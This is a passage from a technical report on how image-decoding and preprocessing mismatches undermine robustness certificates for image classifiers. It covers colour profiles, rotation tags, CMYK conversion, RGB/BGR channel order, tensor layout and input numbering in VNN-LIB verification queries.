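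Greys don't change, because each row of the matrix adds up to 1, but strong colours can change a lot. The matrix makes the blue value of the P3 yellow (255, 255, 84) slightly negative, so this colour has no exact counterpart in sRGB. Clipping sets the blue to zero, a drop of 84 levels. The PNG standard lets the decoder choose between clipping and other ways of treating colours outside the sRGB range, so two programs that both apply the profile may still produce different values for these colours.

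The colour shift from ignoring a P3 profile remains after resizing, unlike the shift from chroma upsampling. Every pixel of a P3 orange patch shifts in the same direction, and the patch's average shifts by the same amount.

### Whether to convert

The certificate requires only that verification and serving code treat profiles alike. Which treatment gives better accuracy depends on the training data.

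Most networks were trained on web images with a loader that ignored colour profiles. If the files in use come from the same mixture, ignoring profiles is the safe choice because it decodes them the same way as the training images. Applying the profiles would improve the picture but also change the network's input.

Colour profiles matter more when their mixture differs between training and deployment. ImageNet predates phones that save photographs in Display P3, so nearly all its images probably store sRGB values or values close to them. An sRGB camera records an orange toy as (215, 93, 31), while a recent iPhone records it as (200, 100, 50). Unconverted phone photographs therefore look slightly faded next to ImageNet's, and converting them to sRGB probably brings them closer to what an ImageNet-trained network learned from. Conversion helps less if the network was trained on a recent collection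 with many P3 files loaded without conversion, because it has learned from both versions.

Image editors and social media services often discard data they don't recognise, which can include the colour profile. A P3 photograph that has lost its profile still contains P3 numbers, but even a program that applies colour profiles will treat them as sRGB. The same pipeline can then produce different arrays from the user's original file and a copy sent through a messaging service.

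### Rotated photographs

A camera held sideways usually stores the picture as the sensor recorded it and saves the orientation, one of eight, in a block of data called EXIF. A viewer uses this to turn the picture. OpenCV also turns it by default, unless the "unchanged" setting or another flag switches rotation off. TensorFlow and Pillow's basic loading function leave the picture as stored, and so does PyTorch's decoder unless the programmer asks for rotation.

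According to OpenCV's documentation, the "unchanged" setting keeps the alpha channel and ignores the image's orientation data. A programmer who switches to it to handle transparent PNG files can accidentally stop OpenCV from rotating photographs.

MMCV, an open-source library for computer vision research, can run different decoders behind the same function. It rotates the picture by default with OpenCV or Pillow, but never with turbojpeg, which people choose for its speed, or with MMCV's TIFF reader.

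Rotating a photograph changes its shape from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 3,000 × 4,000. The usual shrinking and central 224 × 224 crop give both versions the same array size, so later steps cannot detect the rotation from the array's shape. For a landscape with sky at level 220 above ground at level 60, a quarter turn changes half the values by 160 levels. That is 20 times an 8/255 radius, and the L2 displacement is about 172, so no certificate of a useful size covers the change.

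PNG files can also carry an EXIF orientation tag, but Adler and colleagues advise decoders to treat EXIF data in PNG files as historical unless they know it is still valid. Someone may have rotated the image in an editor that left the old tag in place, and a program that applies the tag will rotate the image a second time.

### Files made for printing

Some JPEG files hold four values per pixel, for cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink (CMYK). Most of the decoders that Iglovikov and Kosarevsky tested did not convert such a file to RGB, and those that do can use different formulas. With ink amounts from 0 to 1, two simple ones for red are

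R = 255 × (1 − C) × (1 − K)

R = 255 × (1 − min(1, C + K)),

and green and blue follow the same pattern with M and Y. For inks of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, the first formula gives (184, 82, 41) and the second about (179, 51, 0). Blue differs by 41 levels, five times an 8/255 radius.

Neither formula models real ink. Both convert pure cyan to (0, 255, 255), while a profile for a typical American printing press gives roughly (0, 174, 239). Some files store inverted values, with 0 for full ink, because Adobe's software writes them that way. A decoder that doesn't correct for this turns the example's orange-brown into the almost black (5, 31, 41).

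### How far and how often

None of these differences affects an ordinary upright photograph with 8-bit sRGB values and no transparency. When they do apply, most are several times larger than the radius.

| Difference | Files affected | Shift in the examples, in levels | Multiple of an 8/255 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit values scaled or cut | 16-bit PNG | 1 | 0.1 |
| 16-bit grey clipped | 16-bit greyscale PNG | 223 | 28 |
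| Alpha dropped or blended onto black | PNG with transparency | 80 | 10 |
| Gamma of 1/1.8 applied or ignored | Files with unusual gamma | 17 | 2.1 |
| P3 profile applied or ignored | Recent phone photographs, some web images | 19 to 84 | 2.4 to 10.5 |
| CMYK formula | Files made for printing | 41 | 5.1 |
| Orientation applied or ignored | Photographs with a rotation note | 160 | 20 |

ImageNet contains very few files in unexpected formats. TensorFlow's script for preparing it lists 22 CMYK photographs and one PNG file with a JPEG name among about 1.28 million training images. A team that compared two pipelines on 500 randomly chosen images would have less than a 1% chance of including a CMYK file. It could measure only a tiny displacement on every sampled image and still miss a decoder change that ruins the rare file.

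A product may receive a very different mix of files than ImageNet contains. A hospital system may receive only 16-bit greyscale images, and an app for iPhone users may get a P3 profile with almost every photograph. In these cases the decoding difference affects all or nearly all files, and certified accuracy measured on ImageNet is a poor guide to the product's accuracy.

An attacker can add an orientation tag or a colour profile to an ordinary image file without changing the stored pixels. Verification code that ignores the added data decodes the same array as before, at distance zero from the clean image, even if the serving code applies the data and gives the network a rotated or recoloured image.

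## Red-green-blue or blue-green-red: channel order

Two decoders can recover the same colours from a file but store them in different orders. Most image software stores each pixel's values as red, green, blue (RGB), while some uses blue, green, red (BGR). Both arrays have the same shape and range of values, so a network accepts either one. If a program reads a BGR array as RGB, it swaps the red and blue values, and an orange appears blue.

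### Where the two orders come from

OpenCV is the main source of BGR arrays. According to Packt's *BGR order in OpenCV*, a programming book chapter, OpenCV's first developers chose this order because it was popular with camera manufacturers and software companies. The chapter's example is COLORREF, the Windows colour format, written 0x00bbggrr. In the Stack Overflow thread *Why OpenCV*, Cris Luengo (2021) objects that Windows runs only on machines that store the lowest byte of a number first, so a COLORREF sits in memory as red, green, blue. He suspects that OpenCV's choice rested on a misunderstanding. PyImageSearch's *Image Basics* recounts that Gary Bradski, OpenCV's founder, blamed "the Roman horse's ass", a joking reference to a popular story that traces the width of modern railway tracks back to Roman chariots.

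Caffe, an early deep learning framework, loaded images with OpenCV and kept its blue-green-red (BGR) order. According to *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018), Caffe and its successor Caffe2 use BGR, while TensorFlow and PyTorch use RGB. Networks trained in Caffe were ported to the other frameworks, and their weights still need BGR input.

Neither order is better for learning. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) reports that permuting the colour channels in both the training and the test data did not significantly change the results. Training on BGR images is equivalent to training on RGB images from a different random start, with the first layer's red and blue weights swapped. A team that uses BGR in training, verification and serving therefore has no problem, because the error occurs only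 when two programs use different orders.

### How libraries record the order

Magalhães (2012), in *Improve documentation about imread and cvtColor function behaviour*, complained that OpenCV's documentation didn't clearly state how its image reader, imread, orders the colours, and asked for a note on the function's own page. The low-priority ticket was cancelled, but OpenCV's *Image file reading and writing* now states the BGR order under imread and the related functions, and the default setting is called IMREAD_COLOR_BGR. OpenCV's *Flags used for image file reading and writing* also lists IMREAD_COLOR_RGB, a setting that OpenCV 4.6.0 did not have. The older name IMREAD_COLOR still means BGR.

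Software built on OpenCV can change the order again. *Loads an image from a file* describes an option in the MATLAB version, FlipChannels, that returns RGB. MMCV's imread function has a channel_order argument that defaults to BGR, and it reverses the channels of Pillow-decoded images to match.

| Software | Order | Where a programmer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's imread | Returns BGR by default | Function notes and the name of the setting |
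| MMCV's imread | Returns BGR by default | The channel_order argument |
| Keras, for VGG-16 and VGG-19 | Takes RGB and converts it to BGR | Description of the preprocessing function |
| torchvision | Networks take RGB | Text of an older documentation page |

Keras, a library for building networks, supplies a preprocessing function for each family of pretrained networks. The function for VGG, a family of classifiers from Oxford, converts RGB to BGR and then subtracts each channel's ImageNet mean without scaling, according to Keras' *VGG preprocessing utilities*. OpenCV already loads photographs in BGR, the order VGG needs, so passing one to this function gives the wrong result by swapping the channels back to RGB.

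The example on the same Keras page can also mislead, because it shows the preprocessing for MobileNet, not VGG. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes MobileNet's input as RGB values from −1 to 1. A programmer who copied the example and changed only the network would give VGG the wrong channel order and values about a hundred times too small.

PyTorch's older page *Models and pre-trained weights* states that all of torchvision's pretrained networks expect RGB images. Newer versions of torchvision attach the preprocessing to each set of weights, and PyTorch warns that it can differ even between versions of the same network's weights. The settings for a ResNet, for example, list the crop size, the resizing size and method, the means and the standard deviations, but not the channel order.

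Channel order depends on how a particular set of weights was trained, so the architecture's name doesn't determine it either. *imagenet utils*, a source file from an older TensorFlow release, uses the same RGB-to-BGR conversion for ResNet-50 as for VGG, under a mode called "caffe", while torchvision's ResNet-50 takes RGB. Qiu and colleagues mention Inception, another classifier, as a network that takes BGR, though TensorFlow's networks normally use RGB. Different versions of Inception may explain this.

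When the documentation doesn't give the channel order, the means offer a clue. ImageNet photographs contain more red than blue on average. On Stack Overflow, in *keras vgg16 preprocess input modes*, user3731622 quoted the VGG-16 means as 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68, explicitly in BGR order. The torchvision means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 are about 124, 116 and 104 on the 0–255 scale, so they run from red to blue. If the largest ImageNet mean comes first, whoever wrote the list probably intended RGB order.

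### How far a swap moves the input

Swapping red and blue turns the pixel (200, 100, 50) into (50, 100, 200). Two of its values change by 150 levels, almost 19 times a radius of 8/255. For a whole image with values R and B from 0 to 255, the displacement is

L∞ = max |R − B| / 255

L2 = √(2 × Σ (R − B)²) / 255,

where the maximum and the sum run over all pixels. The factor 2 appears because each difference between red and blue counts once in the red position and once in the blue.

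Swapping red and blue moves an image outside an L∞ region of radius 8/255 if the two values differ by nine levels in even one pixel. A pixel of (130, 127, 121) has that difference, and most people would call it grey. In L2, swapping the channels of a single (200, 100, 50) pixel gives a displacement of 0.83, and six such pixels in an otherwise grey image of 50,176 pixels exceed a radius of 2. If the tint covers the whole 224 × 224 image, the L2 displacement is 1.24 times the root-mean-square difference between red and blue, in levels. A difference of about 1.6 levels is then enough to reach the radius of 2, and a difference of 30 levels gives a displacement of 37.

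Swapping the red and blue channels therefore moves almost any colour photograph far outside the certified region. Unlike a channel swap, a difference between decoders or resizing rules may leave part of the certified radius to cover an attacker's changes.

A grey image has equal red and blue values at every pixel, so swapping the two channels leaves it unchanged and the certificate keeps its full radius. A team that checked its pipelines only on handwritten digits, X-rays or a black-and-white test chart would find identical arrays and could conclude that the code matches. A test card in pure green (0, 200, 0) and magenta (200, 0, 200) would also hide the error, because both colours have equal red and blue values.

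### Means and standard deviations on the wrong channels

A channel swap can pair the normalisation constants with the wrong colours. The effect depends on where in the code the swap occurs. The table shows the results for ImageNet's constants. Each entry gives the pixel levels that a correct pipeline would have to start from to produce the same network input.

| Mistake | Orange-brown pixel | Grey pixel |
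|---|---|---|
| None | (200, 100, 50) | (128, 128, 128) |
| Channels swapped before normalisation | (50, 100, 200) | (128, 128, 128) |
| Channels swapped after normalisation | (69, 100, 179) | (149, 128, 108) |
| Channels correct, constants in reverse order | (222, 100, 31) | (149, 128, 108) |

In the first kind of swap, the code loads the image as BGR and normalises the first channel, which holds blue, with the red constants. That mean and standard deviation are wrong for blue but correct for the first position in the network's input, so the displacement in pixel units is the difference between the red and blue values. The result is the same if normalisation is the network's first layer.

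If the swap comes after normalisation, each value has already been normalised with the constants of its original channel, so even a grey pixel changes. Red rises by 21 levels and blue falls by 20, because the means of the two channels are about 20 levels apart. A grey test image can therefore reveal this error, but not a swap before normalisation.

Reversing only the constants is a smaller mistake, but it still matters for a certificate because it shifts red up and blue down by 18 to 23 levels at every pixel, more than twice an 8/255 radius. Over a 224 × 224 image, the L2 displacement is about 25. The picture only looks warmer, so a person inspecting it might not object. VGG's preprocessing does not divide by a standard deviation, so reversing the means shifts red and blue by the same 19.7 levels everywhere.

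### A true certificate about a different image

Write P for the operation that swaps red and blue throughout an array. P only moves values from one position to another, so it preserves distances:

‖Px′ − Px‖ = ‖x′ − x‖,

in both L-infinity and L2. It sends every array within ε of x to an array within ε of Px, and a second swap brings it back. The region around x therefore matches the region around Px exactly, point for point.

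It is tempting to conclude that a certificate computed with the wrong channel order is as good as one with the right order. Suppose the verification code loads BGR by mistake while the product feeds its network RGB. The verifier proves that f gives the same class to every array within ε of Px. This is true, but Px is the picture with blue oranges, which the product never gives to the network. The matching regions don't help, because f may assign different classes to an array z and its swapped version Pz. What the proof establishes around the real image x is

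for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, f(Pz) = f(Px).

That is a certificate with the full radius and the right centre, but it is for a different function, a network that first swaps red and blue.

Exchanging the red and blue weights in the first layer of a typical image classifier is an easy way to adapt it from RGB to BGR input without adding a step. This layer multiplies the red, green and blue values by weights and adds the products. Suppose one unit has the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. For the RGB pixel (200, 100, 50), it computes 400 − 100 + 25 = 325. If the serving code delivers the pixel in BGR order, as (50, 100, 200), the unit computes 100 − 100 + 100 = 100. With the weights exchanged to 0.5, −1 and 2, it computes 25 − 100 + 400 = 325 again.

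Changing every unit in the first layer this way gives a new network f′ with f′(Px) = f(x) for every x. If a phone's camera code can only deliver BGR, an engineer can deploy f′ on it, and the certificates proved for f on RGB arrays carry over with the same radius. Any normalisation layer inside the network also needs its constants swapped. The equality is exact in real-number arithmetic, but on a real processor the order of addition can still change the last digit, an effect Szász and colleagues studied.

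Exchanging the weights is the right repair when the serving code has the wrong channel order. If only the verification code has the wrong order, exchanging the weights would make the old certificates apply to the product, but its network would then process red as blue and blue as red. In that case, the team has to run the verifier again on correctly loaded images.

The claim that the two regions match also assumes that red and blue have the same radius. In normalised units their radii differ slightly, because each channel has its own standard deviation. If someone writes the bounds of an 8/255 region for RGB and then feeds the network normalised BGR values, the region covers 7.86 levels of blue and 8.14 of red instead of 8 for both.

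### What a swap costs in accuracy

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on phones. They built Android apps around networks that others had trained and ran them on Google's Pixel 3 and Pixel 4. The apps read images from storage instead of the camera so that every version received the same standard test images. The researchers tested six classifiers, including MobileNet, Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 v2, on ImageNet, and two object detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects.

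The baseline used each network's own training preprocessing. The researchers then introduced one error at a time and compared the scores, which also makes it possible to set the channel swap beside other mistakes. (They give the losses in per cent, presumably meaning percentage points.)

| Error | Loss in top-1 accuracy, classification | Loss in mean average precision, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different resizing rule | 1 to 3% | 0.1% |
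| Red and blue swapped | 7 to 19% | up to 4% |
| Values scaled to the wrong range | up to 20% | up to 4% |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39% | not reported |

The 4% figure covers swapped channels and wrong scaling together. It can be a sizeable share of a detector's score, because detectors usually score much lower on COCO than classifiers do on ImageNet. The researchers found no significant change from preprocessing errors in a segmentation network, which labels every pixel.

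They suggest that the range from 7 to 19% depends on how much a network relies on structure rather than absolute pixel values. A network that recognises a bicycle by its wheels loses little accuracy when the frame changes colour. Storing a photograph sideways, as in the previous section, lowers these classifiers' accuracy two to three times as much as a channel swap, even though the researchers write that training for most of them included rotated or flipped images.

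These networks date from 2021 or earlier, and three of the six classifiers are versions of MobileNet, a small design for phones. The figures don't transfer to current classifiers, vision-language models or networks that read text. Vision transformers lost more than convolutional networks in the *SysNoise* colour test, so the loss on other networks could well be larger or smaller.

The average also hides large differences between classes. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports what happened to images that a BGR network had classified correctly when the researchers rearranged the channels as RBG or GRB. The most sensitive classes lost almost everything:

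| Class | Images correct before | Still correct, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a red-brown hound) | 31 | 0% |
| French loaf | 27 | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 1.4% |
| Goldfinch | 48 | 3.1% |
| Pembroke corgi | 41 | 7.3% |

These rearrangements move all three channels. A red-blue swap may do less damage because it leaves green in place, and green contributes most of a pixel's brightness. But a swap would plausibly affect the same classes, since baked food, oranges and brown dogs all have much more red than blue, and coat colour helps to tell dog breeds apart.

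### Why the error can stay hidden

*Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* compares Inception v3's five most likely classes for the same picture in red-green-blue and blue-green-red order. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) names colour order as a cause of "silent errors", in which an evaluation runs normally but some predictions are wrong.

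A channel swap is harder to notice when the network still works fairly well than when it fails completely. A classifier that drops from 70% to 63% on ImageNet is still right 630 times as often as random guessing among 1,000 classes. On ten sample photographs, it would average seven correct answers before the swap and about six after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It takes about 170 labelled images for a 7-point drop to reach twice the sampling error, and about 23 for a 19-point drop.

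Accuracy losses from other sources can also hide a channel-order error. Qiu and colleagues found that converting a network for a phone reduced accuracy by 1 to 2% on its own, and that storing its weights as 8-bit integers could change accuracy by a further 3% either way. A team that expects to lose a few points in deployment may attribute the whole drop to conversion.

Inspecting saved images can also mislead, because OpenCV's function for saving images, imwrite, assumes BGR too. If the code loads a photograph with OpenCV and saves a copy without converting it to RGB, the copy has the right colours even though the network received the channels in the wrong order. If the code does convert to RGB, the network's input is correct but the saved copy looks wrong. An engineer who then tries to correct the copy's colours can end up giving the network the wrong channel order.

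A later change can also undo a correct conversion. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes two equivalent ways to convert an OpenCV image to RGB, either by reversing the colour axis with array indexing or by calling OpenCV's cvtColor function. Code that does both swaps the channels twice and delivers BGR again. The same happens if someone upgrades OpenCV, requests IMREAD_COLOR_RGB and leaves the old conversion in place.

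A channel swap in the verification code lowers certified accuracy because the network misclassifies more images, but the drop is easy to mistake for a weak method. Published figures vary widely between methods, and a team with a new network has no reference value that would make a low number look suspicious. If the team reports only the average certified radius, without comparing the certified classes with the labels, even this sign of the swap can disappear.

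## Tensor layout: NCHW, NHWC and the numbering of inputs in a verification query

Computer memory is one long sequence of numbers, so a program needs a rule, called the tensor layout, that turns a row, a column and a colour into a position in that sequence. Confusing the order of an array's axes moves almost every value to a different part of the picture, whereas swapping red and blue leaves every pixel in its place. Verification tools also depend on the layout, because a verification query often identifies each input only by its number.

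### Two rules for the same picture

Take an image that is H pixels high and W pixels wide, with C colour values per pixel, and count rows (y), columns (x) and colours (c) from 0. The letter N in the names of the layouts stands for the number of images in a batch, which is 1 here. In NHWC, the colours of each pixel lie side by side, and a value has the position

(y·W + x)·C + c.

In NCHW, the whole red plane comes first, then the green, then the blue, and the position is

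(c·H + y)·W + x.

In a 224 × 224 image, the green value at row 10 and column 20 is at position 6,781 in NHWC and 52,436 in NCHW. OpenCV and Pillow produce arrays that store each pixel's colour values together, and TensorFlow's networks take NHWC by default. PyTorch's networks take NCHW, as do convolution layers in the ONNX file format.

An array's shape does not always show how its values are arranged in memory. PyTorch's channels_last option keeps the axes in the order N, C, H, W but stores each pixel's colour values together, which speeds up some networks. Python code that looks up a value by its indices still gets the right one, but a C++ program that reads the memory directly using the NCHW formula gets a scrambled image.

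Camera and video hardware can add unused space to each row. For example, a chip may start every row at a multiple of 64 bytes. A row of 224 pixels takes 672 bytes, so the next row starts at byte 704, leaving a 32-byte gap. Code that ignores the gap shifts each row 32 bytes (almost 11 pixels) further than the one above it, so the picture slants and its colours change from row to row.

### Transposing and reshaping

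Suppose a 2 × 2 image has pixels 0 and 1 in its top row and pixels 2 and 3 below. In NHWC, its twelve values are stored as

r0 g0 b0 r1 g1 b1 r2 g2 b2 r3 g3 b3.

Converting a 2 × 2 RGB image from NHWC to NCHW requires a transpose, which moves each value to its new position. A reshape changes only the axis lengths recorded with the array and leaves the values in the same sequence. Both operations return an array of shape 3 × 2 × 2.

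| Plane | After a transpose | After a reshape |
|---|---|---|
| Red | r0 r1 r2 r3 | r0 g0 b0 r1 |
| Green | g0 g1 g2 g3 | g1 b1 r2 g2 |
| Blue | b0 b1 b2 b3 | b2 r3 g3 b3 |

After the reshape, only r0 and b3 are where the network expects them. Likewise, in a 224 × 224 image, only the red value of the first pixel and the blue value of the last stay in place, out of 150,528 values. Channel c of pixel p, both counted from 0, has position 3p + c in NHWC and c·H·W + p in NCHW. These positions are equal only if 2p = c(HW − 1), which has no other solutions when HW is even. The mean, minimum and maximum of the whole array don't change, because it still holds the same numbers.

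When a program reshapes a full-size photograph this way, the network receives roughly the top third as its red plane, the middle third as green and the bottom third as blue. Even a flat colour changes. A 2 × 2 image of uniform orange (200, 100, 50) becomes one with pixels (200, 100, 50), (100, 50, 200), (50, 200, 100) and (200, 100, 50). Only an image in a single shade of grey stays the same, so a black-and-white test chart can reveal this mistake, although it cannot reveal a red-blue swap.

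The displacement is far larger than any radius in use. If the values in an image have a standard deviation of 50 levels and the misplaced values are unrelated to the correct ones, the L2 displacement of a 224 × 224 image is about √(2 × 150,528) × 50/255, or 108, while a large certified L2 radius is 2.

### When the shape reveals the mistake

Most image classifiers begin with a convolution, a layer that slides small filters over the picture. Its weights fix the number of input channels. If a program passes an array of shape [1, 224, 224, 3] to a PyTorch convolution that expects three channels, the layer treats the second dimension as 224 channels and raises an error. A forgotten transpose therefore usually causes an error on the first run. But if the programmer responds by reshaping the array to [1, 3, 224, 224] instead of transposing it, the error disappears and the picture is scrambled.

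A fully connected layer, which gives every input its own weight, offers less protection against a layout mismatch because it takes a flat list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values in either layout. The dataset's original files store 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue, while Keras loads the same images as 32 × 32 × 3 arrays. A fully connected network trained on rows from the original files needs its inputs in NCHW order, and one trained on flattened Keras arrays needs them in NHWC order. Either network accepts any list of 3,072 numbers, including one in the wrong order. Both orders work equally well if training, verification and serving all use the same one.

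Swapping height and width is another mistake that cannot be detected from the tensor's shape if the image is square. The network then receives the image mirrored across its diagonal, which is equivalent to a quarter turn and a flip. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, a quarter turn alone reduced classifiers' accuracy more than a red-blue swap did.

### How a query numbers its inputs

In a verification task, the VNN-LIB file sets bounds on numbered variables, one for each value that the ONNX network takes. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give a small example in which a network controls a car's speed. Its three inputs are the car's own speed, the relative speed of the other car and the distance between them:

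0 ≤ X_0 ≤ 50, −50 ≤ X_1 ≤ 50, 0 ≤ X_2 ≤ 150.

These bounds do not record that X_2 is a distance. If the car's software put the distance second and the relative speed third, a distance of 120 would reach the network as X_1, far outside the range that the proof covers. A query about a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input variables, and only a numbering convention links each one to a pixel.

Demarchi and colleagues allow two ways of naming the values of an array with several axes. They recommend writing out the index along every axis, as in X_0-2-1. The alternative is to give each value a single number, X_k, where k is "computed using the row-major order". In row-major order the last index changes fastest, so for an image with the axes C, H, W, k is given by the NCHW formula.

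The equation printed with that sentence gives a different order. It reads

k = Σₗ (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₗ₋₁) iₗ,

where dₗ is the length of axis l and iₗ the index along it. The first index has the factor 1, so it changes fastest, which is column-major order. For a colour image the equation becomes k = c + C·(y + H·x). It keeps the colours of each pixel together, as NHWC does, but goes through the pixels column by column. For a CIFAR-10 image the wording and the equation point to different places:

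| Variable | Row-major order, as in the wording | The printed equation |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 | Red, row 0, column 1 | Green, row 0, column 0 |
| X_32 | Red, row 1, column 0 | Blue, row 10, column 0 |
| X_1000 | Red, row 31, column 8 | Green, row 13, column 10 |

The equation is probably a mistake, since NumPy and ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files, use row-major order. A developer who wrote a query reader from the equation would still get a different region for almost every image.

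Even with row-major order, the pixel and channel that an input number refers to depend on the axes that the ONNX file declares. X_1 is the red value of the second pixel if the network takes [1, 3, 32, 32], and the green value of the first pixel if it takes [1, 32, 32, 3]. A query written for one of these networks can run with the other, because both have 3,072 inputs.

Networks converted from TensorFlow are the most likely to cause this confusion. TensorFlow networks usually take NHWC input, while ONNX convolutions take NCHW, so a converter normally places a Transpose operation before the first convolution. Demarchi and colleagues list Reshape and Flatten among the supported ONNX operations but not Transpose, though individual verifiers may support more. Anyone who deletes the Transpose to fit the list also has to renumber the variables in every query. Replacing it with Reshape would produce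 a valid file containing the wrong network.

### Verifiers that store arrays differently

α,β-CROWN, which took first place in VNN-COMP in both 2024 and 2025, runs on PyTorch, whose arrays are row-major. Two of the seven tools in the 2025 ranking, CORA and NNV, run in MATLAB, which is column-major. To use a standard query, a MATLAB tool has to translate the numbering.

According to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, the user specifies the network's axis order by hand when importing an ONNX file. The documented code for images is "BCSS", for batch, channels and two spatial axes. NNV loads the bounds separately from the VNN-LIB file as plain vectors, so the axis code does not apply to them.

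The translation is easy to get wrong because MATLAB fills arrays column by column. If a program reshapes the red values r0, r1, r2, r3 into a 2 × 2 plane, r1 lands below r0 instead of to its right. The same happens in the green and blue planes, so the whole image is mirrored across its main diagonal. The correct translation reshapes the values to width × height × colours and then swaps the first two axes. NNV's guide does not describe this swap, though the tool's code may perform it.

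### Shapes in VNN-LIB 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a new version of the query language in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, type system or semantics, and that solvers had "implemented mutually incompatible variants".

In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query declares a number type and a shape for every input, for example float32 and [1,3,224,224] for an image. It refers to a single value by giving one index for each axis, counting from zero, so in an RGB image X[0,2,10,20] is the blue value at row 10 and column 20. An index beyond the end of its axis makes the query invalid. The network file has to match the declared shape, so a query for [1,3,224,224] cannot run with a network that takes [1,224,224,3], even if the query lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact. The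 release includes free libraries that read and check queries, so verifier developers don't have to write the checks themselves.

These rules remove the ambiguity in the numbering, but several layout mistakes still satisfy them:

- A shape has lengths but no names. In [1,3,224,224], either 224 could be the height.
- A network that takes a flat list declares [1,3072] in both layouts.
- A script can take the values of an NHWC array one after another and write them as bounds on X[0,0,0,0], X[0,0,0,1] and so on. Every index is valid and the region is scrambled.
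- If a network has several inputs, the solver matches them to the query's declarations by their order, not their names. If two cameras deliver images of the same size, a query can exchange them without an error.

Roy and colleagues match by order deliberately, so that a query keeps working when someone exports the network again and the names inside the file change. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to rule out contradictions between its parts. This gives every query a precise meaning, but the person or script that writes the query still has to put each pixel's bounds on the right variable.

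Roy and colleagues expected VNN-COMP to include version 2.0 queries in 2026. Older benchmarks use numbered variables, and anyone translating them has to decide which pixel each number stands for. If they decide wrongly, the new file will look exact but contain the mistake.

### A counterexample can be replayed and a proof cannot

A verifier can usefully report either that the property holds or that it is violated. If it is violated, the verifier supplies a counterexample, which is an input inside the region for which the network gives a forbidden output. Other software can test this counterexample, but it has nothing to test when the verifier reports that the property holds.

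VNN-COMP's organisers check counterexamples with ONNX Runtime. Kaulen and colleagues report that they ignored the outputs the tools supplied, because some were missing and others differed from ONNX Runtime's. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, they accept the claim of a violation if its counterexample passes this check, and otherwise treat the property as proven.

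A numbering mistake can occur in a tool or in the query itself, with different results:

| Who misnumbers the inputs | The tool reports a counterexample | The tool reports a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The developers of one verifier | Running it usually shows that it is false | The answer stands unless another tool finds a real counterexample |
| The author of the query | Running it confirms it | Every tool can agree |

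Suppose a verifier numbers a network's inputs incorrectly. It analyses the network as if the inputs arrived in a different order and finds values that change the class. Each value lies within the bounds for its number, so the counterexample looks valid. ONNX Runtime then puts the values in their proper positions, where they usually don't change the class, and this exposes the error. If the verifier reports a proof instead, there is no input to run, and the proof is about a different network, as it is when verification code swaps red and blue. Outside competitions, most users run only one verifier, so they have no other result to compare with.

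*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a false proof, unrelated to layout, by the competition version of Marabou, the verifier that took third place. On a set of vision transformers, Marabou passed the problem to the optimisation program Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed where the organisers expected one. The fault came to light through the team behind α,β-CROWN, a competing tool.

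Mistakes by the query's author are harder to find, because the verifiers and the organisers all work from the same files. If a script writes the bounds from an NHWC photograph for an NCHW network, every tool receives the same scrambled picture. If the query requires the photograph's correct label, the network will probably misclassify even the unperturbed picture, and certified accuracy will drop to almost nothing, which strongly suggests an error. But some scripts first run the network on the array, then have the verifier try to prove that the network's answer doesn't change. The unperturbed scrambled picture then meets the condition by construction, and a verifier may well prove that this answer is stable around it.

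Roy and colleagues mention proposals for a standard format for proof certificates, files that record a solver's reasoning so that a separate program can check it. Such a program would read the query independently, so it could expose a verifier that numbers the inputs wrongly, but it could not detect that the query itself describes a scrambled photograph.

### Regions that no reordering changes

Some proofs remain valid even when the inputs are numbered incorrectly. Suppose a query lets every input value range from 0 to 1 and asks whether any such image can raise a certain score above 100. Rearranging the inputs turns each image in this region into another image in the region, so the set of possible scores, and therefore the answer, is the same under NCHW, NHWC or a random numbering.

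The same holds for global robustness, the property that no two images within a distance ε of each other get very different scores. Reordering both images in the same way preserves the distance between them, as it did for swapped channels, and leaves the set of all image pairs unchanged. The rate limit that a Lipschitz method calculates for a whole network also stays the same. The radius at a particular photograph can change, because it also depends on the network's winning margin there.

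Normalisation can break this symmetry. With ImageNet's constants, values from 0 to 1 become −2.12 to 2.25 for red, −2.04 to 2.43 for green and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue. If the network takes normalised values, the bounds differ by colour, and a reshape gives some red values the bounds for blue. Exchanging height and width still leaves the bounds correct, because every value stays in its own colour plane. If normalisation is the network's first layer, the bounds are again 0 and 1 for every input.

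Local robustness queries, which account for most of the certified accuracy figures in research papers, are vulnerable to numbering errors because their region is centred on a photograph, and reordering the inputs rearranges that photograph. The exception is a centre with the same value everywhere, such as a plain grey image. Reordering leaves it unchanged, so it can't be used to test the numbering.

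### Layout changes during conversion

Many products don't run the file that the verifier analysed, because engineers convert the network for a phone or a specialised chip, and the converter may change the layout. Networks converted for TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, or for Qualcomm's SNPE normally take NHWC images, even if the original took NCHW.

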